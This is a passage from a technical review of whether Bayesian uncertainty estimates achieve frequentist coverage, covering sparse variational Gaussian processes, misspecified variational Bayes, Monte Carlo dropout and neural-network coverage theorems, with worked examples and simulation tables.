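### When the variational sets cover the function

Nieman and colleagues prove what this means for credible balls around the whole function. Leaving out the coefficients beyond $m$ adds two sums, the first to the squared bias and the second to the squared radius:

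$$\sum_{i>m}\mu_{0,i}^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i>m}\lambda_i.$$

The bias term is at most of order $m^{-2\beta}$ for a truth of smoothness $\beta$, and the radius term is of order $m^{-2\alpha}$ for a prior with exponent $\alpha$. If the truth is at least as smooth as the prior, the radius is at least of the same order as the bias at any cutoff $m$. If the prior oversmooths, the bias can be of larger order than the radius.

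For functions of one variable, bounded truths and $m$ growing more slowly than $\sqrt n$, Nieman and colleagues obtain these results:

- If $\alpha \le \beta$, the coverage of the 95% ball tends to 1 after the analyst multiplies its radius by a factor that grows with $n$, however slowly. This holds however many inducing variables the analyst uses.
- If $\alpha < \beta$ and $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$, coverage tends to 1 without any enlargement.
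- If $\alpha > \beta$, there are truths for which coverage tends to 0, even if the analyst multiplies the radius by any fixed constant. More inducing variables do not help, and neither do fewer.

The number of inducing variables, $m$, matters more for accuracy. With a matched prior, the approximation converges at the best possible rate only if $m$ grows at least like $n^{1/(1+2\beta)}$. In simulations with $n = 2{,}500$ readings and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold was 50. The 95% bands contained the true function with either 30 or 60 inducing variables, but they were much too wide with 30. With 60, most versions of the method closely resembled the exact posterior.

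In one case, using too few inducing variables restores coverage under an oversmoothing prior. The prior variances fall exponentially, $\lambda_i \approx e^{-\tau_n i}$, with $\tau_n = n^{-1/(1+2\alpha)}\log n$. If the number of inducing variables $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$, coverage tends to 1 for every bounded truth, however rough. But the radius of the credible ball grows without limit as data accumulate, because the prior gives a variance near 1 to a growing number of coefficients and the fit doesn't update most of them. With enough inducing variables to make the ball useful, coverage can again tend to 0.

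### Intervals at a single point

Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, derive exact asymptotic results for the function's value at a single point. Their inducing variables come from the prior's covariance matrix at the data points. They prove that the variational variance at any point is at least the exact posterior's variance, and that the variational posterior mean varies no more across repeated experiments than the exact posterior mean. In the limit, variational coverage is therefore at least as good as the exact posterior's, provided the approximation adds negligible bias.

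With enough inducing variables and a Brownian motion prior rescaled to a chosen smoothness (how sharply the function can change near a point), the coverage of 95% intervals tends to 99.4% if the prior is rougher than the true function. If the prior's smoothness matches the true function's, the limit can be any number between 0 and 99.4%, depending on the function. If the prior is too smooth, the limit is 0 for some functions. Travis and Ray also ran simulations with 90% intervals and a prior of smoothness 0.5.

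| Smoothness of the truth | Readings | Inducing variables | Exact coverage | Variational coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 178 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 316 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 500 | 244 | 25% | 25% |

The approximation inherited the exact posterior's coverage, good or bad, in every row. Yet with these numbers of inducing variables, the divergence that variational inference minimises tends to infinity as $n$ grows. The two distributions differ in fine detail that hardly affects the value at a point. Their intervals can therefore be similar even when the divergence is large, so a large divergence does not show that the approximation avoids the exact posterior's coverage problems.

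All these results fix the prior's smoothness in advance. In *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression*, Nieman and Szabó (2025) use the evidence lower bound to choose the smoothness from the data, and prove that the variational posterior still converges at the best possible rate for a range of smoothness levels. They do not prove coverage, which already required the polished-tail condition for exact posteriors with data-driven smoothness.

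### Linear inverse problems

Randrianarisoa and Szabo (2023), in *Variational Gaussian Processes For Linear Inverse Problems*, extend inducing variables to indirect measurements, including the Volterra operator, the heat equation and the Radon transform, which is the mathematical model behind CT scans. They prove that the variational posterior concentrates around the true function as fast as their bound for the exact posterior, provided $m$ is large enough. For a mildly ill-posed problem the rate is

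$$n^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)/(1+2\alpha+2p)} \quad\text{with}\quad m \ge n^{1/(1+2\alpha+2p)}.$$

The condition on $m$ is the cutoff from the smoothness theorems, beyond which the data provide little information about the coefficients. An ill-posed problem therefore needs fewer inducing variables than a direct one. For $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the formula gives about 46 inducing variables for direct readings and 10 for the Volterra operator. The heat equation needs only a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

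These theorems are about convergence, not coverage. Randrianarisoa and Szabo list coverage as an open problem and write that their approach does not extend to it directly, though they suggest that the techniques behind the regression results could work in principle.

In their heat-equation simulation, with 8,000 readings and six inducing variables, the variational 95% bands were similar to the exact ones and contained the true initial temperature at most points. The approximation took 50 milliseconds, compared with more than half an hour for the exact posterior. With three inducing variables, the bands were much wider and the estimate was worse.

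However, the prior variances in this simulation are $e^{-0.1i^2}$, while the true coefficients shrink only like $i^{-2}$. The tenth coefficient lies five prior standard deviations from zero, and the twelfth lies 25. For true coefficients like these, the 2013 theorem on exponential priors for the heat equation shows that the exact posterior's coverage tends to 0 when the analyst observes the whole output function with noise. An approximation that accurately reproduced this posterior would have the same problem.

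### Variational inference under a wrong model

Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, study models with a fixed number of parameters and a wrong likelihood. As data accumulate, the mean-field posterior narrows to the same best-fitting wrong value $\theta^*$ as the exact posterior, because a distribution concentrated on one point has no correlations for the mean-field approximation to discard. If the model leaves out a constant offset in the instrument, the variational interval therefore settles around the same wrong value as the exact interval.

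In large samples, the exact posterior has precision matrix $nV$, and the mean-field posterior keeps only the diagonal of that matrix. Either posterior's width may differ from the spread of the estimate over repeated experiments, which follows the sandwich variance. Wang and Blei point out that intervals from a variational posterior narrower than the exact one can still have at least nominal coverage, because the exact intervals may be far too wide.

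The two-parameter example shows how the errors combine. Suppose the parameters are regression weights with a flat prior and a posterior correlation of 0.9, and the analyst assumes a noise variance of 1.

| True noise variance | Exact 95% interval | Mean-field 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 95% | 61% |
| 1/4 | 99.99% | 91% |

Variational approximation introduces an error when the model is correct and adds to an existing error when the model understates the noise. When the model overstates the noise, the two errors partly offset each other, and the mean-field interval's coverage is closer to the nominal level than the exact interval's. The fitting procedure is not designed to produce this offset, and an analyst who does not know the real noise cannot tell which case applies. *Bend to Mend* (2025) proposes a deliberate correction that recalibrates variational intervals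 to the nominal coverage while keeping the computation similar.

Wang and Blei's results are more reassuring for predicting new observations. They show that when the model is wrong, the distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions tends to zero as the amount of data grows, but the distance between the exact predictive distribution and the one that generates the data does not. In a simulation, they fitted a ten-topic model to documents generated from 15 topics. With at least 200 documents, variational inference predicted about as well as a sampler that draws from the exact posterior. They advise anyone interested in prediction to look for a better model before trying to correct the approximation.

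That advice does not carry over to the part of the spread that comes from uncertainty about the parameters. This part shrinks to zero in both distributions as data accumulate, so an error in it hardly affects the prediction of a noisy new observation. But the relative error can persist. In the example, the mean-field variance of each weight remains 19% of the exact posterior variance however much data the analyst collects, so it still understates epistemic uncertainty. MC dropout corresponds to a different variational family, so neither the mean-field results nor those for inducing variables determine the size or direction of its error.

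## What Monte Carlo dropout computes

Engineers first used dropout to stop neural networks from overfitting, or memorising the quirks of their training data. Gal and Ghahramani argue that it also approximates a Bayesian posterior. Theorems about exact posteriors apply to dropout's error bars only if that approximation is close enough.

### The algorithm

The random switching begins in training. For each training example, the algorithm switches off every unit with probability $r$, the dropout rate, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error of what remains. The training loss usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a new input, $T$ runs at the same rate give outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$ with average $\hat\mu$, and the variance of the prediction is

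$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t - \hat\mu)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is the noise precision, one over the variance of the noise in the data, so the first term is aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is meant to be epistemic uncertainty. Standard dropout runs the full network once, with its weights multiplied by $1-r$, so it gives no spread.

Averaging over random runs was already known as model averaging, as Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge. Their new claim concerned the spread.

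### From a Bayesian model to the dropout loss

The derivation starts from a Gaussian process whose covariance is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Replacing that average with one over $K$ randomly drawn units produces a neural network with $K$ hidden units and normal priors on its weights. The derivation can also start from this Bayesian network, without the Gaussian process. The weights have prior variance $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. A small $\ell$ allows large weights and therefore functions that change quickly.

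The next step is to choose a variational family. Let $w_j$ be the vector of weights leading out of unit $j$. Under the approximate posterior,

$$w_j = z_j m_j, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r.\end{cases}$$

Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights has the same effect as switching the unit off, so every draw from this distribution is one run of a dropout network. Training adjusts the vectors $m_j$, but the user fixes the probabilities of the switches $z_j$ in advance.

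Variational inference then maximises the evidence lower bound, which rewards fit to the data and penalises divergence from the prior. With normal noise, the fit term is an average squared error over all possible patterns of switches. Nobody can sum over them all, so the algorithm draws one random pattern per example, exactly as dropout training does. The divergence from the prior comes to approximately $(1-r)\ell^2\|m_j\|^2/2$ for each unit, plus a constant. After division by $\tau n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, the quantity to minimise is

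$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2\tau n}\sum_j \|m_j\|^2.$$

This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. If $\lambda$ is the weight-decay constant that the engineer chose, then

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2\tau n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau = \frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2}{2n\lambda}.$$

Setting the dropout rate, weight decay and length scale therefore also sets the noise level. With $r = 0.1$, $\ell = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 1,000 examples, $\tau$ is 4.5 and the noise has standard deviation 0.47. With 10,000 examples and the same settings, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.49, even though collecting more data does not make the measurements noisier.

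### Where the derivation approximates

Drawing one pattern of switches per example is harmless because it gives an unbiased estimate of the fit term. The approximation of the divergence term is less well justified. Gal and Ghahramani first replace each of the two possible values of $w_j$ with a narrow normal distribution. They then approximate the divergence for a large number of hidden units, assuming that the vectors $m_j$ are distributed like draws from a normal distribution, which may not hold for trained weights.

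They also have to shrink the two normal distributions to points, which makes the divergence tend to infinity. To avoid this, they stop at the smallest width a computer can represent and treat the resulting large number as a constant. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the divergence is undefined at the limit, because dropout puts all its probability on two points and a normal prior gives any two points probability zero.

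The loss survives this problem. Hron and colleagues subtract a constant that grows without limit as the width shrinks, and prove that what remains has a definite limit, which they name the quasi-KL divergence. For one unit it works out as

$$\frac{(1-r)\,\ell^2\|m_j\|^2}{2} + r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the weight-decay penalty again, so training proceeds as before. But training no longer maximises a lower bound on the evidence. Using the new objective to choose the prior could favour priors that suit the dropout family over priors that suit the data. This may be why practitioners usually tune these settings on held-out data instead. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

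Even a perfect derivation would not have guaranteed coverage. The appendix to the original paper states that the dropout model "is not calibrated", because a Gaussian process is not calibrated either. Its uncertainty depends on the covariance function that the user chose. Gal and Ghahramani recommend comparing the spread for one input with the spreads for others. A standard deviation of 5 is worrying if nearly all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but reassuring if they lie between 10 and 15.

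### A network with one weight

The one-number example from the earlier sections is small enough that we can compare dropout with the exact posterior. An analyst takes $n$ readings of $0.1\mu$, each with noise variance 1. The equivalent network has one input, fixed at 0.1, and one weight $w$, which estimates $\mu$. Suppose the average reading is 0.15, so the least-squares estimate of $\mu$ is 1.5. The dropout rate is 0.1, and there is no weight decay.

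Averaged over the two positions of the switch, the part of the training loss that depends on the fit is

$$0.9\,(0.15 - 0.1w)^2 + 0.1\,(0.15)^2.$$

The second term does not contain $w$, so training returns 1.5, just as it would without dropout. Repeated runs of the trained network then give 0 in 10% of cases and 1.5 in the other 90%. Their standard deviation is $1.5\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.45$.

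| Readings | Sampling error of the estimate | Dropout standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The sample size has no effect on dropout's spread, which is less than half the sampling error in the first row and 45 times that error in the last. The spread and the sampling error agree only near $n = 494$. The spread does change with the dropout rate. A rate of 0.5 would give a standard deviation of 0.75, and a rate of 0.01 would give 0.15.

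The comparison so far omits the weight decay that Gal and Ghahramani's derivation calls for, but including it does not make dropout's standard deviation shrink with more data in the earlier example. With that example's prior (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) and the weight decay set by their formula, the factor $1-r$ multiplies both the misfit and the penalty and cancels. The fitted weight therefore equals the exact posterior mean, which is 0.30 at $n = 100$ and 1.44 at $n = 10{,}000$. Dropout's standard deviation is always 0.3 times the fitted weight, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.43 between those sample sizes, while the exact posterior's falls from 0.45 to 0.10.

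A 95% interval, computed as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from 0.31 to 1.49 times the fitted weight, so it can never contain zero. The coverage for fixed true weights is as follows.

| Readings | Truth | Exact posterior | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 91% | 100% |

The exact posterior fails only in the second row. Dropout fails both there and when the true value is 0, where the exact intervals perform best. In this example, knowing the exact posterior's coverage would not have helped predict dropout's coverage.

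### Seeing the same data twice

The insensitivity to sample size extends from one weight to any network. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the data set leaves a network's dropout distribution unchanged. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data, and copying every example doesn't change the average, so the best weights stay the same. The distribution of the switches also stays the same, because the user has fixed the dropout rate.

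An exact posterior would narrow if it treated the copies as new observations. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since nobody wants a method's uncertainty to shrink just because the data were duplicated. But the proof would also apply to new data that gave the same average loss as the original data at every setting of the weights, which is nearly the case when the sample is large. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not converge as the data grew, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled versions of the data was much more reasonable.

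The lemma assumes that the weight decay is constant. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fixed prior requires weight decay to fall as the data set grows, as the formula for $\lambda$ confirms. The lemma therefore does not apply when the prior is fixed, but the problem may remain. In the one-weight example, reducing the weight decay in this way makes the spread grow.

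A spread that never narrows leads to bad decisions when a program uses it to decide what to try next. Suppose a program must choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other. It draws one dropout sample of each machine's value and plays the machine with the higher sample. On every play, however many came before, dropout has the same fixed chance of switching off all the units behind the better machine's estimate. Osband and colleagues prove that the program's losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a sounder posterior approximation, losses grow only with the logarithm of that number.

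### Spread that follows the size of the output

Real networks have many units, and their random omissions partly average out. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out the effect for $K$ weights that add up to one output. After training without weight decay, the ratio of the dropout standard deviation to the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{K(1-r)}}.$$

A wider network therefore has a smaller spread. The formula contains neither the number of observations nor the noise in them, and it makes the spread proportional to the output. This proportionality makes sense when only the units change, since expressing a length in millimetres instead of metres should multiply the spread by 1,000. But it also makes the spread 10 times larger for a length of 10 metres than for a length of 1 metre, which is not justified when both are measured with the same tape measure.

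Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 observations averaging 10. When they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 10 at a dropout rate of 0.2, the dropout standard deviation rose from 0.24 to 0.28. The same change raises the standard error of the average from 0.018 to 0.18.

Verdoja and Kyrki found the same dependence on output size in a small nonlinear network trained on 32,000 noiseless examples. They also tested a network with a bias in its last layer, a constant that dropout does not affect. When trained on noisy data with a constant average, this network set its weights to zero and stored the average in the bias, so the spread vanished despite the noise. They suggest confining dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between spread and output size.

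That advice conflicts with the derivation, which requires dropout before every layer of weights. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani describe using dropout in only some layers as a mixture of Bayesian estimates and single best values.

### Switches that ignore the data

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) compares dropout with a posterior that has an exact formula. The true function is a sum of ten fixed bumps with random heights, and the analyst knows the shapes of the bumps and the noise level. With ten switches, dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions. None of them is the true function, so dropout gives the true function probability zero, and the divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite. The divergence is 3.2 for a mean-field normal approximation and 0.84 for a normal approximation that allows full correlations.

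A thousand draws from the exact posterior would also miss the true function, yet they could give excellent intervals, so assigning it probability zero is not the most serious problem. The positions of the 1,024 functions matter more. Each one is the fitted function with some of its bumps removed, so their positions depend on the algorithm and carry no information about which heights the data leave uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that the dropout distribution has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one, although Gal and Ghahramani had presented these peaks as an advantage.

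They also interpret dropout as a change to the prior. Each weight has an on-off switch, and under the prior, the switch is off with probability $r$. A Bayesian would use the data to update beliefs about both the weight and the switch. MC dropout instead gives the weight a single best value and draws the switch from its prior.

In the one-weight example with the weight fixed at 1.5, the readings at $n = 100$ are 3 times as likely with the weight "on" as with it "off". The missing update would therefore lower the probability of "off" from 10% to about 3.5%. At $n = 10{,}000$ the factor is about $10^{49}$, but dropout still switches the weight off in one run out of ten.

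### Uncertainty between clusters of data

An analyst with data at two separate places would expect more uncertainty in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues prove that some dropout networks cannot express this, however anyone trains them. Their Theorem 2 covers networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the common kind that output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones on unchanged. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the variance of the output is

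$$r(1-r)\sum_j w_j^2\,\max(0, a_j(x))^2,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the signal arriving at hidden unit $j$, a linear function of the input plus a constant, and $w_j$ is the unit's output weight. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other. It is therefore convex, and so is the sum. A convex function on a line segment is never higher than at the higher of its two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at $x = -1$ and at $x = 1$, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them.

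Theorem 1 gives a slightly weaker limit for mean-field normal approximations. On certain lines, such as those through the origin, the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of their variances. In the same example, the standard deviation at 0 is at most 0.14. Both proofs assume that the output weights are independent. Correlations between these weights could contribute negative terms and let the variance rise in the middle.

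Exact Bayesian linear regression has this convexity too, so it is a fault of the approximation only if the network's exact posterior lacks it. Foong and colleagues tested this by fitting a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in a plane, using several methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampler that can come very close to the exact posterior, gave a markedly larger spread between the clusters than at them. So did the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. Dropout and the mean-field approximation were as confident between the clusters as at them, so they missed uncertainty that the exact posterior would have shown.

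### What depth makes possible

In principle, deeper networks avoid this limit. By Theorem 3 of the same paper, networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function at the same time, as closely as desired, on a closed and bounded region. This holds for any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The construction is simplest with mean-field normal weights. One unit in the second hidden layer computes the target mean, and its outgoing weight is nearly fixed. Another computes the square root of the target variance, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the target variance without changing the mean. The construction for dropout is harder because no individual dropout weight can be nearly fixed.

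The theorem fails if dropout also applies to the inputs, as it does in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. With $D$ inputs, all of them are off with probability $r^D$, and the network's output then does not depend on the input. If its average outputs at two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the two variances add up to at least $r^D(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2/2$, whatever the depth. With one input, a dropout rate of 0.1 and averages of 0 and 1, at least one of the standard deviations is 0.16 or more. This bound quickly becomes negligible as $D$ grows.

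Theorem 3 guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Foong and colleagues compared each method's standard deviation with that of the limiting Gaussian process along the line between the two clusters. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. They then started training from a network whose mean and variance already matched a reference with wide uncertainty in the gap. Training removed the extra uncertainty, so a poor starting point cannot fully explain the problem. The objective seems to be at least partly responsible.

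The consequences appeared on real data from ship engines. Each method started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one for which its predictions were most uncertain. The table compares the resulting test error with the error after choosing examples at random. On this scale, always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, by uncertainty | Gaussian process, at random | Dropout, by uncertainty | Dropout, at random |
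|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout's uncertainty was much worse than choosing without guidance, and with more layers it made little difference. Foong and colleagues found that dropout kept choosing from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. One would expect this from Osband's lemma.

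These are small regression problems with few inputs, where exact or nearly exact answers are available for comparison. They provide less evidence about large image classifiers, for which nobody has an exact posterior.

### Letting the data choose the rate

Much of the criticism assumes a fixed dropout rate, and defenders agree that a fixed rate is a mistake. The original paper on MC dropout tuned the rate by trying several values and keeping the one that gave held-out data the highest probability. This takes a lot of compute for large networks, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers if each has its own rate.

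In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) instead learn the rate during training. They observe that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which would ruin the fit. Their objective restores the terms $r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$, which are constant when the rate is fixed. These terms push the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks, while the data push it towards zero with a force that grows as they accumulate. An on/off switch has no gradient for training to follow, so the method replaces it with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

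In a test on a noisy straight line, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units learned dropout rates near 0.5 from ten data points. With 10,000 points, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic spread also fell. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero. In a large network that labels road scenes, the learned rates also improved calibration.

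So the spread can respond to the amount of data. Whether it responds by the right amount is another matter, and in the one-weight example it does not. With negligible weight decay and an average reading of $\bar y = 0.15$, minimising the objective by hand gives

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{n\bar y^2/2}}.$$

At $n = 100$ the learned rate is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.65, not far from the sampling error of 1. At $n = 1{,}000$ the standard deviation is 0.005 and the sampling error is 0.32, so the spread is about 60 times too narrow, whereas the fixed rate left it too wide in large samples. Learning the rate adds the update that Le Folgoc and colleagues found missing, but only for the switch. The weight still has a single value when the switch is on, so the spread disappears once the data determine that it is on.

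Wide networks lose their uncertainty far more slowly, as the straight-line test shows, because switching off one unit among a thousand has little effect. But no theorem guarantees that they lose it at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee of how fast it converges or how far it ends up from exact inference. Foong's Theorem 2 holds at every dropout rate, so learning the rate does not affect it.

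### Dropout without Bayes

The other reply is to drop the Bayesian claim. Each pattern of switches defines a smaller network, and MC dropout averages the predictions of many such networks and measures how much they differ. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, traces this idea to the inventors of dropout, who regarded sampling many of these smaller networks as the more correct way to average and scaling the weights as a substitute that takes less computation.

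Both interpretations are still used. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes Monte Carlo dropout as both approximate Bayesian inference and a form of ensemble, while the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents it as variational inference.

Some objections no longer apply if Monte Carlo dropout is interpreted as an ensemble. An ensemble need not include the true function or match a posterior, and an undefined divergence does not matter if the method is not meant to minimise one. The objections about the duplicated data set, the scaling with output size and the convex variance still apply, because they concern the spread of the predictions itself.

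It is also an unusual ensemble, because its members share one set of weights and differ only by noise whose size depends on the user or the training objective. Separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. In Seoh's experiments, the spread of the thinned networks' predictions depended heavily on the settings. He fitted a network with one hidden layer to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 widened the spread, but at 0.9 it narrowed again as the prediction flattened into a nearly horizontal line. After only 40 passes through the data, the network fitted badly but showed almost no uncertainty.

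If we interpret MC dropout as an ensemble, it has no function-space prior that could be too smooth and no posterior whose coverage its intervals could share. The coverage theorems for inverse problems therefore do not apply to it, and no other theorem guarantees that its intervals have 95% coverage.

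## Whether the inverse-problem results carry over to neural networks

Premise 2 of the argument against dropout's warnings is that a prior on a network's weights can ruin coverage, just as a prior on an unknown function can. This is true for one simple kind of network, where the equations are the same in both cases.

### Networks with fixed features

Suppose that training adjusts only the last layer. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into fixed features $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_K(x)$, and the output is $\sum_j a_j\phi_j(x)$. If the matrix $\Phi$ holds the features of every training input, the training outputs are

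$$y = \Phi a + \text{noise}.$$

This has the same form as the deblurring problem, with the weights $a$ in place of the sharp image and $\Phi$ in place of the blur. The singular value decomposition of $\Phi$ gives a change of coordinates that splits the problem into separate problems with one unknown each, and each has its own factor $\kappa_i$. If the weights have independent normal priors of equal variance, the earlier coverage formula applies to each of these problems.

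| Inverse problem | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Unknown function | Function that the network has to learn |
| Forward operator | Map from the weights to the outputs at the training inputs |
| Coefficient with a small $\kappa_i$ | Combination of weights that barely affects those outputs |
| Smoothness of the prior | Weight prior and architecture together |

Suppose 100 training examples have two uncorrelated features that vary around zero, with standard deviations 1 and 0.01. The noise and both weight priors have variance 1, and the true weights are 1 and 3. The data count for 99% in the estimate of the first weight but only 1% in the estimate of the second. The second weight's 95% interval is roughly $0.03 \pm 1.95$, and it practically never contains 3.

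Whether this matters depends on the input for which someone wants a prediction.

| Features of the new input | Coverage of the function's value | Coverage of a new noisy reading |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.01)$, typical of the training data | 93% | 95% |
| $(0, 1)$, unlike the training data | 0% | 42% |

On inputs like the training data, the second feature is so small that its weight has little effect on the predictions, so an analyst who tests the model on held-out data from the same source would find nothing wrong. The noise also hides part of the error, because an interval for a new reading has to be wide enough to cover the noise as well.

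For linear regression with many weights, *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* gives a formula for the limiting average coverage when the true weights come from a different distribution than the prior. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein -- von Mises Theorem* (2019) extends the comparison of squared bias with variance to a wider class of regression models with Gaussian priors. Random inputs cause no special difficulty, since they only make $\Phi$ random, and the theorem on Darcy flow already assumed readings at random locations.

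### When every layer learns

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the prior becomes irrelevant in large samples, does not cover a neural network's weights, even though there are finitely many of them. The theorem requires the data to identify the parameters, and data cannot identify the weights because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 50 units therefore has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent orderings, which all fit any dataset equally well.

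The theorem for nonlinear inverse problems does not apply to the weights either. In *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, Baek and Papagiannouli assume that different unknowns always produce different noiseless data, but different weights can produce the same network function. Treating that function as the unknown restores uniqueness, but its prior is then no longer Gaussian, and their proof needs a Gaussian prior. The change of coordinates also fails because the features, and therefore the poorly determined directions, now depend on the weights.

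Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, give an example in which two networks compute the same function but have very different posteriors. If a trained network's output is never negative, inserting a single-unit layer just before the output leaves the function unchanged. But an analyst who puts a prior on the last layer now has one uncertain weight instead of many, and the intervals become far too narrow. A coverage theorem for networks therefore has to specify the architecture as well as the function.

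### Coverage theorems for trained networks

Some theorems exist for neural networks, and the easiest cases are again single summaries of the function. Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, prove that credible intervals have valid coverage for linear and quadratic summaries of the function learned by a sparse network, in which most weights are zero. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves a similar result for the importance of each input variable, but the centre of the posterior must first be corrected, because otherwise the interval never contains the true value.

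Franssen and Szabó's own theorem concerns the whole function. Their method splits the data in two and trains an ordinary network on the first half. It then discards the last layer, treats the outputs of the remaining network as fixed features, and uses the second half to compute a posterior for new last-layer weights. They prove that credible balls cover the true function in large samples if the analyst multiplies their radius by a constant times $(\log n)^3$. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the function's smoothness, that the network is sparse, that training nearly reaches the best possible fit, and that the features hardly overlap.

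They tested the method on ordinary dense networks, repeating the test 1,000 times for each sample size. One of the two true functions has the coefficients $i^{-3/2}\sin(i)$ that Knapik and colleagues used in their simulations, and the other has $i^{-3/2}\sin(i^2)$.

| Radius multiplied by | First function, $n=1{,}000$ | First function, $n=50{,}000$ | Second function, $n=1{,}000$ | Second function, $n=50{,}000$ |
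|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ (2.6 to 3.3) | 89% | 93% | 83% | 0.3% |
| $\log n$ (6.9 to 10.8) | 95% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The unmodified 95% ball never contained the true function. For the second function at $n = 50{,}000$, the typical error was nearly four times the radius. This is probably because the posterior is computed as if the learned features were exactly right, so it leaves out any error in them. That amounts to a prior that gives zero probability to every function the features cannot represent, and more data in the second half cannot correct it.

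This is the clearest case of a network losing coverage in the same way an inverse problem does. But the result is for a posterior over one layer, and a prior over all the weights would allow for some uncertainty about the features.

### Random features

The analyst can compute everything exactly for networks with random features, where the weights into the hidden layer are random and stay fixed, and only the output weights have a posterior. *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression* (Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee, 2023) compares the squared error of the posterior mean with the variance that the posterior assigns to its predictions, as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples all grow. As in the smoothness theorems, this comparison largely determines whether a credible ball contains the truth.

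The answer depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise:

- With far more hidden units than examples and plenty of noise, the variance matches the error, provided the analyst chooses the penalty on the weights that minimises the error.
- With far more hidden units than examples and little noise, the variance exceeds the error, so the credible ball is conservative.
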